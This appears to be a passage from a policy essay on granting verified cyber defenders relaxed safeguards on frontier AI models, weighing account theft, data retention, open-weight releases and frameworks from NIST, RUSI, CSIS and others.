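Once a provider has relaxed both the filters and the model's refusals for an exempted account, that account becomes much more useful to a thief. To notice a theft, the provider has to compare requests over days or weeks, so it needs to retain data. Anthropic at first told API customers with zero data retention to open a separate workspace with retention turned on if they wanted to join its verification programme. It later accommodated organisations with an existing exemption from retention.

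Retaining records of prompts can exclude the defenders whose work is most confidential. A provider can reduce this problem by letting customers keep the records themselves, but a hospital whose prompts aren't allowed to leave its premises still can't use the hosted model. Better screening therefore gives the hospital more reason to want open weights.

A rival's open release reduces the value of both screening and exemptions. Suppose helping an attacker does 50 times as much harm as helping a defender does good (*H* = 50*B*). Under the earlier rule, a model should then decline a request once attackers make up more than about 2% of the people sending it. If a new open model would give nine out of ten attackers the same help anyway, the extra harm from answering falls to 5*B*, and this limit rises to *B*/(*B* + 5*B*), or about 17%.

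But defenders can use the open model too. If nine in ten of them would also get the same help elsewhere, the benefit of answering falls in the same proportion and the limit returns to 2%. So the argument for relaxing the blocks depends on defenders finding it harder to switch than attackers do. This is probably true of a company that must approve every new supplier, and less true of an independent hunter.

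The release also removes much of the advantage that approved defenders had. CyberScoop reported that intelligence agencies from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year despite companies' restrictions. A provider should decide before then which blocks it will relax and which fixes defenders need to finish first.

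### Where published frameworks disagree

NIST puts some of these steps in a different order. It has developers first identify likely attackers and plausible harms, then measure the model, add safeguards and choose a form of release based on the remaining risk. The seven questions put the release decision earlier because many safeguards stop working once someone has the weights. NIST's order works well for a hosted model, but for an open one it works only if testers remove the safeguards before estimating the remaining risk. NIST allows for this but doesn't make it the default.

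NIST is also cautious about head starts. It supports giving verified defenders a model early, but notes that many old systems can no longer receive patches. Private access won't fix those systems, however long it lasts, so answering question 7 requires estimating how many must be replaced or disconnected.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several layers of safeguards, but it sets no order and leaves the combination to each developer. Layers are useful when they fail for different reasons, since an attacker who gets past one may still face another. One stolen login that defeats several layers makes them less useful, which is why the seven questions count exemptions as a change to the whole system.

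*Asymmetry by Design* bases a model's restrictions on its most dangerous ability. If a model reaches level 5 in one area of hacking and level 2 in another, on a scale from 0 to 6, the developer should choose restrictions suited to level 5. This rule is sensible for weights, because a recipient gets every ability together, but too blunt for a hosted model whose provider can block the dangerous area and leave the other open. Like the seven questions, the paper treats wide access as more reasonable when open models are already as capable.

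Ee and Kraprayoon, two of the researchers behind the 2025 proposal for differential access, now think the debate pays too much attention to who gets a model. They want governments to help choose the defenders who need support first, turn models into usable tools and send engineers to install them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, similarly argues that models help defenders when trusted access comes with quick prioritisation and effective repairs. Question 3 is whether defenders can use the weights, but a developer could answer it honestly and still lack the money or local knowledge to help them.

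The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting models does more harm than good in the long run, partly because countries that fear losing American models may turn to Chinese ones. This objection is strong when the restricted model is only slightly better than an open one, but weaker when it is far ahead, because even a few months of restricted access could give suppliers time to repair software that people in excluded countries also use.

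Other critics accept restrictions but don't want developers alone to choose who benefits. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, argues that no single organisation should decide who gets advanced access, however good its intentions. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls for shared benchmarks and a more accountable process across the industry. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which gives these concerns some support. Lobbying favours applicants with money and connections, and the bounty hunter and the volunteer maintainer are unlikely to have much of either.

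Shared standards would change who answers questions 6 and 7, but whoever answers them would still need evidence. A committee that saw only a company's own tests could repeat the company's mistakes. It would be more useful if it could test applications itself, hear appeals from defenders who were refused access and compare how quickly different partners fix the flaws they find.
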